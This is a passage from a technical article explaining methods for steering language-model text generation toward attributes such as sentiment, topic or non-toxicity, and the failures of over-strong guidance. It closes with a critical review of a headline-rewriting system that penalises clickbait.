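The ban allows either digit at the start, so half the texts begin with 1, and all of those must continue as 100. It doesn't account for the fact that an opening 0 leads to a valid text half the time and an opening 1 only a quarter of the time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) identifies this failure to account for what can follow as the root of the problem. As a result, the ban can make improbable texts much more common, which *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) calls amplification.

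An exact classifier at strength 1 weights the two openings by 1/2 and 1/4, which is correct. Strength 3 cubes those weights, which makes 100 too rare. An opening's correct weight is the average of its cubed final scores, but guidance uses the cube of their average. The final scores here are 0 or 1, so cubing them changes nothing and the correct weights are still 1/2 and 1/4. High strength therefore penalises openings that seldom lead to the attribute without guidance, even though later guidance could have steered them there.

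The simplest unbiased remedy is to generate complete texts without guidance and discard those that fail, but this is impractical when few succeed. Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others. The results approach the intended distribution as the number of partial texts grows. The method converged with significantly fewer partial texts when it also used a hidden Markov model's estimate of how likely a valid ending was. The distortion matters most to a user who needs a representative range of texts, while an editor who wants one good headline may never notice it.

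### Gradients on hidden states

PPLM, the gradient-based method of Dathathri and colleagues, avoids scoring candidates one by one. It works as follows:

1. The base model processes the prefix and stores keys and values, the internal numbers through which earlier tokens influence later ones.
2. An attribute model scores the text and the predicted next token. Its gradient shows how to change the stored numbers to raise that score.
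3. PPLM moves the numbers a small step in that direction, with a KL-divergence term to keep the predictions close to the original ones. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
4. The base model predicts the next token from the altered numbers. PPLM blends these probabilities with the original ones and samples a token.

The attribute model can be as small as a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier. Human judges found 46.9% of the guided texts on topic, compared with 11.1% of the unguided texts. For sentiment, guidance raised the success rate from 19.3% to 39.6%. Choosing the best of several unguided texts did about as well on sentiment (41.5%), and choosing the best of several guided texts reached 73.7%.

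Simple reweighting of the output probabilities did worse than PPLM on both tasks, and Dathathri and colleagues concluded that altering the hidden states was more effective. But their reweighting considered only the next token. FUDGE, which also reweights but looks further ahead, later beat PPLM on topic control. Krause and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL took 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM, compared with 0.06 seconds without guidance.

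### A language model as the classifier

GeDi scores every word in the vocabulary with two passes of a small language model, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of the tens of thousands of words. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on texts that began with their label, so it predicts different next words after "positive" and after "negative". Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification. If the text so far is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a candidate word has a probability of 0.004 after "positive" and 0.001 after "negative", the probability that the text is positive with that word added is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.001), or 0.8.

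Words that are equally likely under both labels get a score of 0.5, so features shared by both kinds of training text cancel out. Krause and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on film reviews and prompts from the openings of book chapters. When the small model wrote the text itself with the positive label, raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When it only guided GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2%. Average positivity on a five-point scale was 3.18 for the unguided model, 3.65 with positive guidance and 1.98 with negative guidance. With PPLM, the positive and negative averages were 3.53 and 2.62. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token.

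Evidence from every earlier word accumulates, so after a long cheerful passage the calculated probability that the text is positive would be close to 1 whatever word came next, and the guidance would weaken. To correct for this, GeDi divides the accumulated log-probabilities by the length of the text. Krause and colleagues also trained the small model partly as a classifier, which raised the share of texts on the requested topic from 61% to 74%.

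### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts uses two separate language models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text:

new logit = base logit + guidance strength × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

This multiplies the base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power of the guidance strength. In the example above the ratio is 4, so a strength of 2 multiplies the word's probability relative to a neutral word by 16. GeDi's scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would multiply it by only 2.6 at the same strength.

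Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM) and used an outside classifier to measure how often at least one was toxic:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
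| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert was trained on 1.4 million non-toxic comments, but used alone it was barely safer than GPT-2. Most of the benefit came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Small experts removed as much toxicity as large ones but made the text less predictable. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor, was enough to match GeDi.

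GeDi's perplexity of 60 seems inconsistent with its original evaluation, in which human raters scored the quality of its detoxified text at 3.44 out of 4, slightly above GPT-2 XL's 3.23. The two tests used different prompts and sampling methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

Sitdikov and colleagues questioned whether the guide needs to be a language model. They repeated the toxicity test with an off-the-shelf classifier and a different outside judge. When both methods sampled from the top 20 tokens, 3.3% of prompts led to a toxic continuation with the classifier, compared with 6.4% with DExperts, and perplexity was also lower. The classifier had no training on prefixes, but toxicity is a favourable case because a single word is often enough to reveal it, even in unfinished text.

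### Contrasting two prompts

A capable language model can produce the contrast without extra training. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) ran the same model three times per token: on the text alone, on the text preceded by polite example sentences, and on the text preceded by toxic ones. They then compared the last two predictions as GeDi does.

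Classifier-free guidance, which came from image generation, needs only two passes. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given a continuation is proportional to the continuation's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without it. This ratio takes the place of the classifier:

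new score = log P(token without prompt) + strength × (log P(token with prompt) − log P(token without prompt))

At a strength of 0 the prompt has no effect, 1 is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the changes the prompt makes. These strengths are therefore not comparable with those for FUDGE. If the prompted model is treated as the base model, a strength of 3 here is a guidance strength of 2 in the general formula.

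The comparison can also use a second prompt instead of none. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a chatbot's default instructions with edited ones, such as a request for a sad or enthusiastic reply. At a strength of 3, people judged the guided reply better at following the instructions than the ordinary one in 75% of comparisons, and it was as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined at strengths of 4 and above.

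On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a guidance strength of 1.5 raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 73.6% to 81.3%. Guidance helped less in programming. A small code model solved 11.0% of problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. With 100 attempts per problem, even a strength of 1.1 reduced the share solved from 22.0% to 20.1%, because the attempts became less varied.

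In their derivation, Sanchez and colleagues treat the token-level corrections as if multiplying them together gave the same correction for the whole text. *Cola2* (2026) cautions that reweighting tokens this way does not guarantee that result, for the same reason that strength 3 failed in the three-digit example.

Ratios are also unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, while another has 0.0001 with it and 0.000001 without it. At a strength of 3, the second token becomes more likely than the first, although the prompted model would choose it only once in 10,000 times. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the prompt, much as DExperts does with its shortlist.

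According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), classifier-free guidance is still not widely used to run large language models. One reason is probably that it nearly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues argue that a model with this guidance performs about as well as a model twice its size, and they found no significant difference between the two on five of nine benchmarks. The method also depends on a prompt that already moves the model in the right direction, whereas a classifier can use labelled examples to learn an attribute that is hard to put into words.

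## What happens when guidance is too strong

A guidance strength above 1 can make up for a cautious classifier, but every method described so far produces bad text if the strength is raised too far. In attribute collapse, fluency drops rapidly once the strength passes a critical value. In reward hacking, the guiding model's score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. The text can also stay fluent but over-amplify the attribute, like the headline about the North Carolina bathroom law.

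| Failure | Typical output | Guiding classifier's score | Evidence of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute collapse | Repeated attribute words or strings of nonsense | Usually high | Perplexity jumps, or the text has few distinct words |
| Reward hacking | Whatever the classifier overrates, fluent or not | Still rising | Ratings from people or an unrelated model fall |
| Over-amplification | Readable text that overdoes the attribute | High | A separate judgement of how much is appropriate |

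These failures can occur together. A string of cheerful nonsense is a case of collapse, and also of reward hacking if the classifier scores it higher than a sensible cheerful sentence. Perplexity alone is an unreliable measure of these failures because nonsense raises it but repetition lowers it, as happened when Yang and Klein added large bonuses to topic words. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, therefore also measured distinctness, the number of different words or short phrases in a text divided by the total number.

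### Why the text collapses suddenly

Suppose a headline can continue with a sensible word, with base probability 0.3, or a nonsensical one, with base probability 0.001. The classifier correctly scores the sensible word 0.6, but it wrongly scores the nonsensical word 0.9 because it was not trained on anything like that word in this position. Each extra unit of guidance strength then multiplies the odds of the nonsensical word against the sensible one by 1.5.

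At a strength of 5, the sensible word is still 40 times as likely as the nonsensical one. At 10 it is 5 times as likely, at 14 the two are about equal, and at 20 the nonsensical word is 11 times as likely. The text therefore looks fine over a wide range of strengths and then deteriorates quickly. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely words, and if the classifier overrates a few hundred of them, their combined probability can degrade the text well before 14.

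After the first bad word, both models continue from a prefix unlike their training data, which makes the classifier's next scores even less reliable. Words that the classifier scores too highly also cause reward hacking. Some systems cap the score so that exceeding a set level brings no extra reward.

### High scores for broken text

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attribute collapse" in *Air-Decoding*. They used GPT-2 Medium to generate 50 positive and 50 negative continuations of each of 15 openings, such as "The movie" and "Once upon a time". A separate classifier, trained on Yelp reviews, checked whether each text had the requested sentiment. Three people also rated 100 texts from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the requested sentiment.

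| Method | Requested sentiment, by classifier | Perplexity | Relevance, by people | Fluency, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 2.54 | 3.56 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 4.03 | 3.96 |

One of GeDi's positive texts began "Once upon a time flourished shone cardinal laurel" and soon lapsed into made-up words. A negative book review from DExperts became a list of variations on "waste of my time". A classifier that had not been used to guide GeDi still detected the intended sentiment in 94% of its texts. Evidently, a second classifier can also give high scores to strings of emotional words. The table shows that a high score can go with poor text, but it gives only one guidance strength per method, so it does not show whether scores rise as quality falls.

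The comparison also favors Air-Decoding. Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi at a strength of 160 and DExperts at 2.4. Gu and colleagues, using the same base model for a similar task, had stopped at 120 and 1.6 because the text degenerated at higher settings. GeDi and DExperts would probably have looked better at lower strengths, though with weaker control.

### Narrowing the gap between attribute words and ordinary words

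Zhong and colleagues traced the collapse to an imbalance in the classifier's scores, which are much higher for words that express the attribute than for the ordinary words that make a sentence grammatical. Like GeDi, Air-Decoding compares the predictions of a positive and a negative language model. In the paper's example, after the text "The painting", the positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. GeDi's calculation scores "good" at 0.909 and "of" at 0.375, although only "of" fits the sentence.

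Air-Decoding first replaces each probability p with −1/ln(p). This keeps the words' ranking but shrinks the ratios between their values. For example, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 differ by a factor of ten, but their replacements, 0.434 and 0.217, differ by a factor of two. The final scores become 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of". At a guidance strength of 10, the original scores favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, and the new scores by about 40.

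When Zhong and colleagues increased the guidance strength using the original scores, the text usually had the right sentiment, but its perplexity kept climbing. With the new scores, accuracy was similarly high and perplexity stayed within a stable range. They also counted how many of the 200 most likely tokens at each step after guidance were in the top 200 for both the base model and the classifier. At high strengths, this was about 10% with the new scores and 1% with the old ones, so the old scores left the model with very few words that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

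With fewer than 500 training examples, the method again let perplexity rise with guidance strength, but with 1,000 or more, perplexity stayed stable. The text also became somewhat less varied, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.844 at a strength of 10 to 0.785 at 140. The original scores damaged fluency less on topic control than on other tasks.

Part of the benefit may come from weaker guidance. For the two words in the example, the new scores at a strength of 10 have the same effect as the old ones at about 4.2. But weaker guidance can't be the full explanation, because Zhong and colleagues used a strength of 140 for sentiment. At that strength, even the new scores would favour "good" by a factor of more than 10²², so real gaps between words' scores must usually be far smaller than in the example. Zhong and colleagues leave the fundamental reason their method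 works to future research.

### Forcing the attribute where it does not belong

Gu and colleagues instead argued that the problem is that guidance pushes equally hard at every position, even where the attribute makes no sense. They used PPLM to steer GPT-2 toward military topics after the opening "The potato". At the lowest of three strengths, the model wrote about the potato's popularity in Europe. At the middle strength, it wrote about the army attacking a potato plant. At the highest, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon wrote "it was war war for war".

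The problem started after the words "world's first". The base model's top candidates for the next word included "vegetables", "crops" and "foods", none of them military, but guidance moved "war" to the top. Later in the same text, a mention of the British navy would have been natural.

The CAT-PAW system adds a regulator that multiplies the guidance strength by a factor recalculated at each step. The simpler version adds up the base model's probabilities for a list of attribute keywords and divides the total by a fixed threshold. For military topics with PPLM, the threshold was 0.01. If the base model gives military words a combined probability of 0.002, the regulator cuts the strength to a fifth, and if it gives them 0.03, the regulator triples it. For sentiment, the list includes both positive and negative words, so when the target is positive, guidance is also strong where the base model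 is likely to write "awful" and has to be steered toward positive words. A second version replaces the keyword list with a small trained network that predicts how relevant the next token will be to the attribute.

Gu and colleagues tested the regulators on four guidance methods with two openings that make a positive continuation difficult, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They plotted perplexity against positivity, as judged by a separate classifier, and fitted a straight line to the smooth part of each curve. A lower slope means that the text loses less fluency as it becomes more positive.

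| Method | Slope without regulator | With trained regulator | With keyword regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 67.1 | 56.8 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 38.3 | 29.8 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 35.7 | 17.7 |

For FUDGE, increasing the probability of a positive text by 10 percentage points raised perplexity by about 7 points without a regulator and by less than 2 with the keyword version. The improvement was smaller with 15 easier openings, where FUDGE's slope fell from 53.6 to 36.7. The trained regulator did worse than the keyword list in every row, which Gu and colleagues attribute to noise in its automatically generated training labels.

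In detoxification, the regulator strengthens guidance when the base model is about to use a toxic word and weakens it elsewhere. On two prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the regulator reduced PPLM's toxicity from 44.1% to 35.9% and its perplexity from 31.8 to 20.8, close to the unguided model's 19.6. With DExperts, perplexity fell by a similar amount, but toxicity rose slightly, from 29.1% to 30.9%.

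Keyword lists don't distinguish between the meanings of a word. "Tank", "company" and "win" are on the military list, so a sentence about a fish tank can switch the guidance on. Gu and colleagues found military topics harder to control for this reason.

### More strength without more control

Stronger guidance doesn't always produce more of the attribute. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) tested FUDGE as a baseline for their own method, at every whole-number strength from 1 to 9. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, continued 1,000 toxic openings, guided by a small recurrent network trained on toxic comments. A larger model, fine-tuned on the same collection of comments, measured the toxicity of the continuations, and the language model Gemma 3 rated their fluency and coherence from 0 to 100.

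| Guidance strength | Mean perplexity | Coherence | Texts with toxicity above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 18.8 | 42.7 | 33.2% |
| 1 | 20.3 | 41.6 | 33.5% |
| 2 | 26.5 | 41.8 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 36.4 | 40.1 | 33.1% |
| 5 | 54.4 | 40.1 | 31.7% |
| 7 | 75.2 | 38.8 | 32.5% |
| 9 | 81.8 | 38.9 | 30.6% |

Perplexity quadrupled, but toxicity barely changed. With 1,000 texts per setting, values in the last column can vary by about 3 percentage points either way, so even the drop at a strength of 9 may be due to chance.

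Strong guidance damaged some texts much more than others, which the average perplexity doesn't show. Median perplexity was 18.0 without guidance, 18.8 at a strength of 2 and 19.2 at 9. At the highest strength, half the texts looked about as predictable as they did without guidance, while the other half must have averaged more than 140. The modest fall in coherence also suggests that a minority of the texts were badly broken. A developer who read only a handful of outputs or checked only the median could easily have missed the problem.

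Cardei and colleagues don't explain why FUDGE failed to reduce toxicity, but the toxic openings are a likely cause. If the classifier already expects a toxic text, it might give one candidate a 2% chance of leading to a non-toxic text and another 1%. That difference is small enough to be an error, but FUDGE weights candidates by these probabilities, so the first gets twice the weight of the second, and 512 times the weight at a strength of 9. Arora and colleagues had also found that a FUDGE-style classifier did little for a chatbot facing toxic prompts.

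PPLM did reduce toxicity in the same test, to 16.1% of texts, but coherence fell to 18.9. Median perplexity rose to 34.1, so the damage was spread across most of the texts. Cardei and colleagues' method, which guides a diffusion language model, produced no texts above the toxicity threshold. However, the same model was used both to guide the method and to measure toxicity, so the result cannot rule out reward hacking.

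### Adjusting the strength at each step

In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) adjust the guidance strength using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. They reason that guidance does the least harm where the base model gives probability to many reasonable continuations. In a test on a chatbot model, average entropy was 3.04 for prepositions and similar words, which grammar largely determines, against 4.81 for nouns and 5.00 for adjectives.

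ECO calculates one entropy from the base model's probabilities for its top candidates and another from the classifier's scores for the same tokens. Each gives an exponent:

exponent = 1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

The system raises the base model's probabilities to the first exponent. It raises the classifier's to the second, multiplied by the ordinary guidance strength. Since Shin and colleagues always pick the highest-scoring token, only the ratio of the exponents matters:

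effective strength = guidance strength × classifier exponent / base model exponent

Both exponents lie between 1 and 2, so the formula can at most double or halve the strength. The usual change is probably much smaller. If the average entropies above are typical of the formula's inputs, guidance is only about 7% stronger at an adjective than at a preposition.

ECO improved control in dialogue. Shin and colleagues asked models to reply with a given emotion and set the guidance strength so that the replies were as grammatical as unguided ones. A separate classifier then checked the emotion. ECO raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0% with FUDGE and from 79.9% to 82.8% with DIRECTOR. Human raters also scored DIRECTOR higher with ECO than without it, at 3.19 versus 2.82 out of 5 for emotional accuracy and 3.15 versus 2.75 for grammar and coherence.

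These results came from a chatbot with 176 million parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy on the same data rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and asking for the emotion in the prompt achieved 76.3%. ECO helped the larger model more on a second set of conversations, about practical matters such as trains and hotels. Accuracy there rose from 65.7% to 68.5% for emotion alone, and from 59.6% to 65.8% when the reply also had to serve a given purpose, such as asking a question.

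Entropy is easy to calculate and needs no keyword list, but it contains no information about the attribute. After "one of the world's first", the base model may assign similar probabilities to a dozen foods. ECO would apply strong guidance here, whereas CAT-PAW would reduce it because none of the likely words is military. ECO also gives the classifier more weight when it strongly favours a few candidates, which helps only if the classifier is right.

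### Removing implausible tokens

A plausibility threshold excludes any token that the base model considers very unlikely, whatever its classifier score. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used one with classifier-free guidance to make chatbots follow their standing instructions. They adapted it from *Contrastive Decoding*, a 2022 method that compares the predictions of a strong and a weak language model. A token remains available only if

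probability of the token ≥ α × probability of the most likely token

where α is a number between 0 and 1. All other tokens get a score of minus infinity, so no guidance strength can bring them back.

Mu and colleagues set α to 0.1. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, other tokens must have at least 0.09 to stay in, and usually none does. If the most likely token has only 0.05, any token with at least 0.005 stays in, which may leave dozens of choices. A fixed shortlist of 200 tokens doesn't adapt, so after "The United States of" it would still contain "America" and 199 tokens that are almost certainly wrong.

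The threshold would prevent the sudden collapse in the earlier example, where the nonsensical word had a probability of 0.001 and the sensible one 0.3. With α at 0.1, the cutoff is at least 0.03, which excludes the nonsensical word at any guidance strength.

Mu and colleagues found that the threshold brought modest gains. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model followed all its instructions in 66.6% of cases without guidance, 77.2% at a strength of 1.9 and 75.1% at 2. These strengths are low (1 is ordinary prompting), so the results don't show how well the threshold protects against extreme settings.

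Like a shortlist, a high α also limits control when only an unlikely word would express the attribute. The threshold applies to only one token at a time, so a text can pass at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. For example, if ten tokens in a row are each a tenth as likely as the most likely token at that step, the sequence is ten billion times less likely than if the most likely token had been chosen each time.

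### Fluent text can still exaggerate

With the keyword regulator, FUDGE continued "My dog died" with "in a beautiful, easy-going way that my children will cherish". The regulator made the positive words fit the grammar, but hardly anyone would write this sentence about a dead pet. Human raters gave this combination of methods the highest positivity rating of all those that Gu and colleagues tested.

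The plausibility threshold has the same limitation. In the earlier headline example, the base model gave "reports" a probability of 0.60 and "shocking" 0.10. With α at 0.1 the cutoff is 0.06, so "shocking" stays in, and at a guidance strength of 3 it is still the most likely word. Raising α to 0.2 would exclude it, but only because it is too improbable relative to "reports". The same rule would exclude an equally improbable word that made the headline livelier without exaggerating. It would also keep "shocking" wherever the base model gave it a high enough probability.

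Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method would struggle with clickbait, because no list of keywords can capture the style. "You won't believe" is three ordinary words, and whether it exaggerates depends on the story that follows. Lowering the guidance strength would reduce the exaggeration but also leave dull headlines dull, so a penalty model has to limit the exaggeration instead.

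## Adding a penalty for excess: engaging headlines without clickbait

Subtracting a second model's score strengthens the push toward a wanted attribute if that model represents the opposite of the attribute, and weakens the push if it represents an excess. DExperts subtracts the predictions of an anti-expert trained on toxic text, which adds to the push toward non-toxic text. A penalty on clickbait works against the push toward engaging headlines, because the words that make a headline engaging also tend to make it look like clickbait.

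The headline that could continue with "reports", "reveals" or "shocking" shows how two penalty models differ. The engagement scores for these words are again 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, added as raw probabilities at a guidance strength of 3. One penalty model scores dullness, the exact opposite of engagement, at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The other scores clickbait at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Both have a penalty weight of 1.

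| | reports | reveals | shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Guidance only | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Guidance and penalty on dullness | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Guidance and penalty on clickbait | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Subtracting dullness gives the same result as raising the guidance strength from 3 to 4, and carries the same risks. Subtracting clickbait makes "shocking" less likely and "reveals" more likely. It can do both because the clickbait score separates these two words by 0.7, while the engagement score separates them by only 0.3. If the clickbait score equalled the engagement score, the penalty would only lower the guidance strength from 3 to 2. A penalty on excess is therefore useful only if the penalty model can distinguish moderate from excessive use of the attribute.

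### Clickbait as too much of a legitimate device

The headline system of Aperstein and colleagues depends on that distinction. They list ten devices that headline writers use to attract readers, and describe a legitimate and a clickbait use of each. Five of the ten pairs, paraphrased, are:

| Device | Legitimate use | Clickbait use |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Leaves out some detail but states the main fact | Withholds essential facts to force a click |
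| Emphasis | Matches the wording to the importance of the event | Claims more than the article supports |
| Emotion | Brings out feelings that the story implies | Stirs up fear or outrage out of proportion to the facts |
| Unfinished story | Signals that there is more to read | Leaves out the outcome to create a cliffhanger |
| Question | Raises a real uncertainty | Assumes something false or inflates the stakes |

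The pairing is new. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025), by Nofar, Portal and colleagues, including Aperstein, had listed the same ten devices only as clickbait tactics.

Independent evidence suggests that the effect of at least one headline device depends on how much of it is used. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 experiments by Upworthy, an American publisher known for headlines that many people called clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The researchers scored each headline for concreteness by averaging published ratings of its words, on which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. These scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgements of 176 people.

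More concrete headlines got more clicks in experiments where the headlines were vague overall, but extra concreteness reduced clicks where they were already very concrete. This may explain why nine earlier experiments on headlines that withhold information disagreed. Readers avoided such headlines in three of them, preferred them in two, and showed no clear preference in four. Those experiments mostly sorted headlines into two kinds instead of measuring how much each one withheld.

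The result supports treating the information gap as something to adjust by degree, and it suggests that a headline can withhold too much even to attract readers. But the result is about clicks, and an editor's limit could be well below the point at which clicks start to fall. The other nine devices may also behave differently.

### Training the two guides

Aperstein and colleagues took their neutral headlines from Reuters, through a public collection of real and fake news. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to write one clickbait version of each headline that exaggerated up to three of the ten devices but kept the facts. Each headline was labeled for whether it was clickbait and which devices it used. The researchers set aside 20% of the Reuters headlines for testing before generating any clickbait, so each headline and its clickbait version stayed in the same split.

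The researchers used this data to fine-tune two copies of BERT, a small language model from Google that suits classification. The penalty model estimates the probability that a headline is clickbait, and the attribute classifier scores each of the ten devices separately. Both were trained on prefixes that kept the labels of their full headlines, with short prefixes counting for less. They also added a full stop to complete headlines but not to prefixes, so that the models could distinguish finished headlines from unfinished ones.

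On the test headlines, the penalty model achieved an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen clickbait headline scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Aperstein and colleagues call the result expected, since they had prompted GPT-4o-mini to write the clickbait. The test is also easy for a reason they don't mention. Reuters journalists wrote all the neutral headlines, so a classifier could score well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's habits of phrasing. That skill would be of little use in guidance, where a language model writes all the candidates. The paper also doesn't report AUROC by prefix length, so readers can't tell how accurate the model is on the first few words.

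The attribute classifier had a harder task. It was best at recognising lists, superlatives and curiosity gaps, and worst at sensationalism and vague references. It also tended to confuse emotional triggers with sensational phrasing.

Some of this confusion may come from the labels. Aperstein and colleagues print four examples of their generated clickbait, and in three of them the headline doesn't fit its label. "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry" is labeled as lists and superlatives but contains neither. "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate" is labeled as an emotional trigger but is clearly a curiosity gap. The headline labeled as a curiosity gap includes the phrase "shocking delay in debt limit", which is more exaggeration than curiosity gap. If many labels fit this poorly, the classifier will have learned to recognize sensational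 writing in general rather than ten separate devices.

### What the penalty did to the headlines

In the general formula, the attribute score is the sum of the chosen device scores, and the penalty score is the clickbait probability. The user sets each device to 1 to encourage it, 0 to ignore it or −1 to discourage it. According to the README for the project's code, ApartsinProjects' *NewsReWrite*, the base model is Llama 3 8B Instruct. The README also describes two additions: the guidance strength builds up over the first few tokens, and a bonus for ending the headline at a suitable length discourages rewrites that stop too early or run on.

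Aperstein and colleagues rewrote five headlines at a guidance strength of 0.5, with a penalty weight of 0 and then of 1. Three of them are:

| | Arctic | Lockheed Martin | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters headline | Arctic drilling hits speed bumps in U.S. tax bill | Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says. | Apple case exposes ongoing government rift over encryption policy |
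| Penalty weight 0 | Frozen ambitions stall in the unexpectedly icy waters of fiscal legislation. | What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin? | What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy. |
| Penalty weight 1 | Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze. | Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers? | Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets. |

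The Arctic headline is the clearest success. The penalised version is shorter and drops an overworked metaphor, although neither version mentions drilling. The Lockheed Martin result is mixed. The penalised headline states that the company won a contract, which the other version turns into a question. But the penalised headline also leaves out the sum and hints at a cost to taxpayers that is not in the original. The Apple headline got worse, because only the penalised version contains "Behind Closed Doors" and "Secrets", which suggest concealment.

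The remaining two rewrites are no more restrained. With the penalty, the rewrite about a gambling boom in Venezuela still contains "desperate" and adds "troubled" and "frenzied". The football rewrite drops Harry Kane's personal record and Dortmund's defeat, and replaces them with a question about whether Kane's "unstoppable form" will bring a new era of success.

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty made headlines more restrained and more faithful to the source while leaving them engaging. Their evidence is the five rows. They report no human ratings, clicks or automatic measure of meaning, and list human judgements and real engagement data as future work. The README describes a fuller evaluation, with two measures of similarity to the source headline, a check for invented facts by a GPT model, and a sweep over both weights, but the paper gives no results from it. One headline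 per setting is also too few to separate the penalty's effect from chance if the system draws its tokens at random.

The README may also explain why two of the five penalised headlines end in a question mark. The instructions for generating clickbait banned question marks and exclamation marks. If the published guides were trained on data made this way, the penalty model's training data had no clickbait headlines with question marks, so the model would not have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of clickbait. The system could then easily use a rhetorical question to keep its engagement score without incurring the penalty.

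### Two guides trained on one distinction

The published design raises further doubts, though what follows is reasoning from the formula and the training data, which no experiment has yet tested.

Aperstein and colleagues labelled every headline that used a device as clickbait and all others as neutral. Their table of devices includes legitimate uses, but the training data has no examples of these labelled as engaging without being clickbait. The attribute classifier therefore learned each device from exaggerated cases, and the penalty model learned to detect whether any device was present. The two models had the same target for a headline with one device.

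Suppose both guides give a candidate the same score, s. With the published settings, they contribute 0.5s − 1s = −0.5s in total. The system then steers away from the device the user asked for, and the base model with no guides would produce more engaging headlines. The result depends on the number of devices, because the paper's formula adds their scores. With two devices that each score s, the guides cancel out, and with three they contribute +0.5s. The README averages the device scores instead, so the total is −0.5s however many devices the user chooses.

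Even with the penalty on, the published headlines use plenty of devices. So either the two scores differ in practice or the base model was already writing that way, perhaps because it was prompted to.

The second possibility is plausible because the guidance is weak. A single device score lies between 0 and 1, so at a strength of 0.5 it can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. A word with a probability of 10% could rise to about 15% if it got the highest score and every other word got the lowest. The penalty, at a weight of 1, can change the odds by up to a factor of 2.72. It would cut the same word to about 4% if that word got the largest penalty and every other word got the smallest. Real differences between candidates will usually be smaller, though they can add up over a headline.

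These limits apply to the formula in the paper. The README adds the guides' scores to the base model's probability instead of its logarithm, which gives them far more influence. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.50 and a clickbait score of 0.6, another has 0.01 and 0.1, and their device scores are equal. In the paper's formula, the penalty reduces the first token's advantage from 50 to 1 to about 30 to 1. In the README's formula, the totals before adding the device scores are −0.10 and −0.09, so the second token ranks higher even though it is 50 times less likely under the base model. It is unclear which version produced the published headlines.

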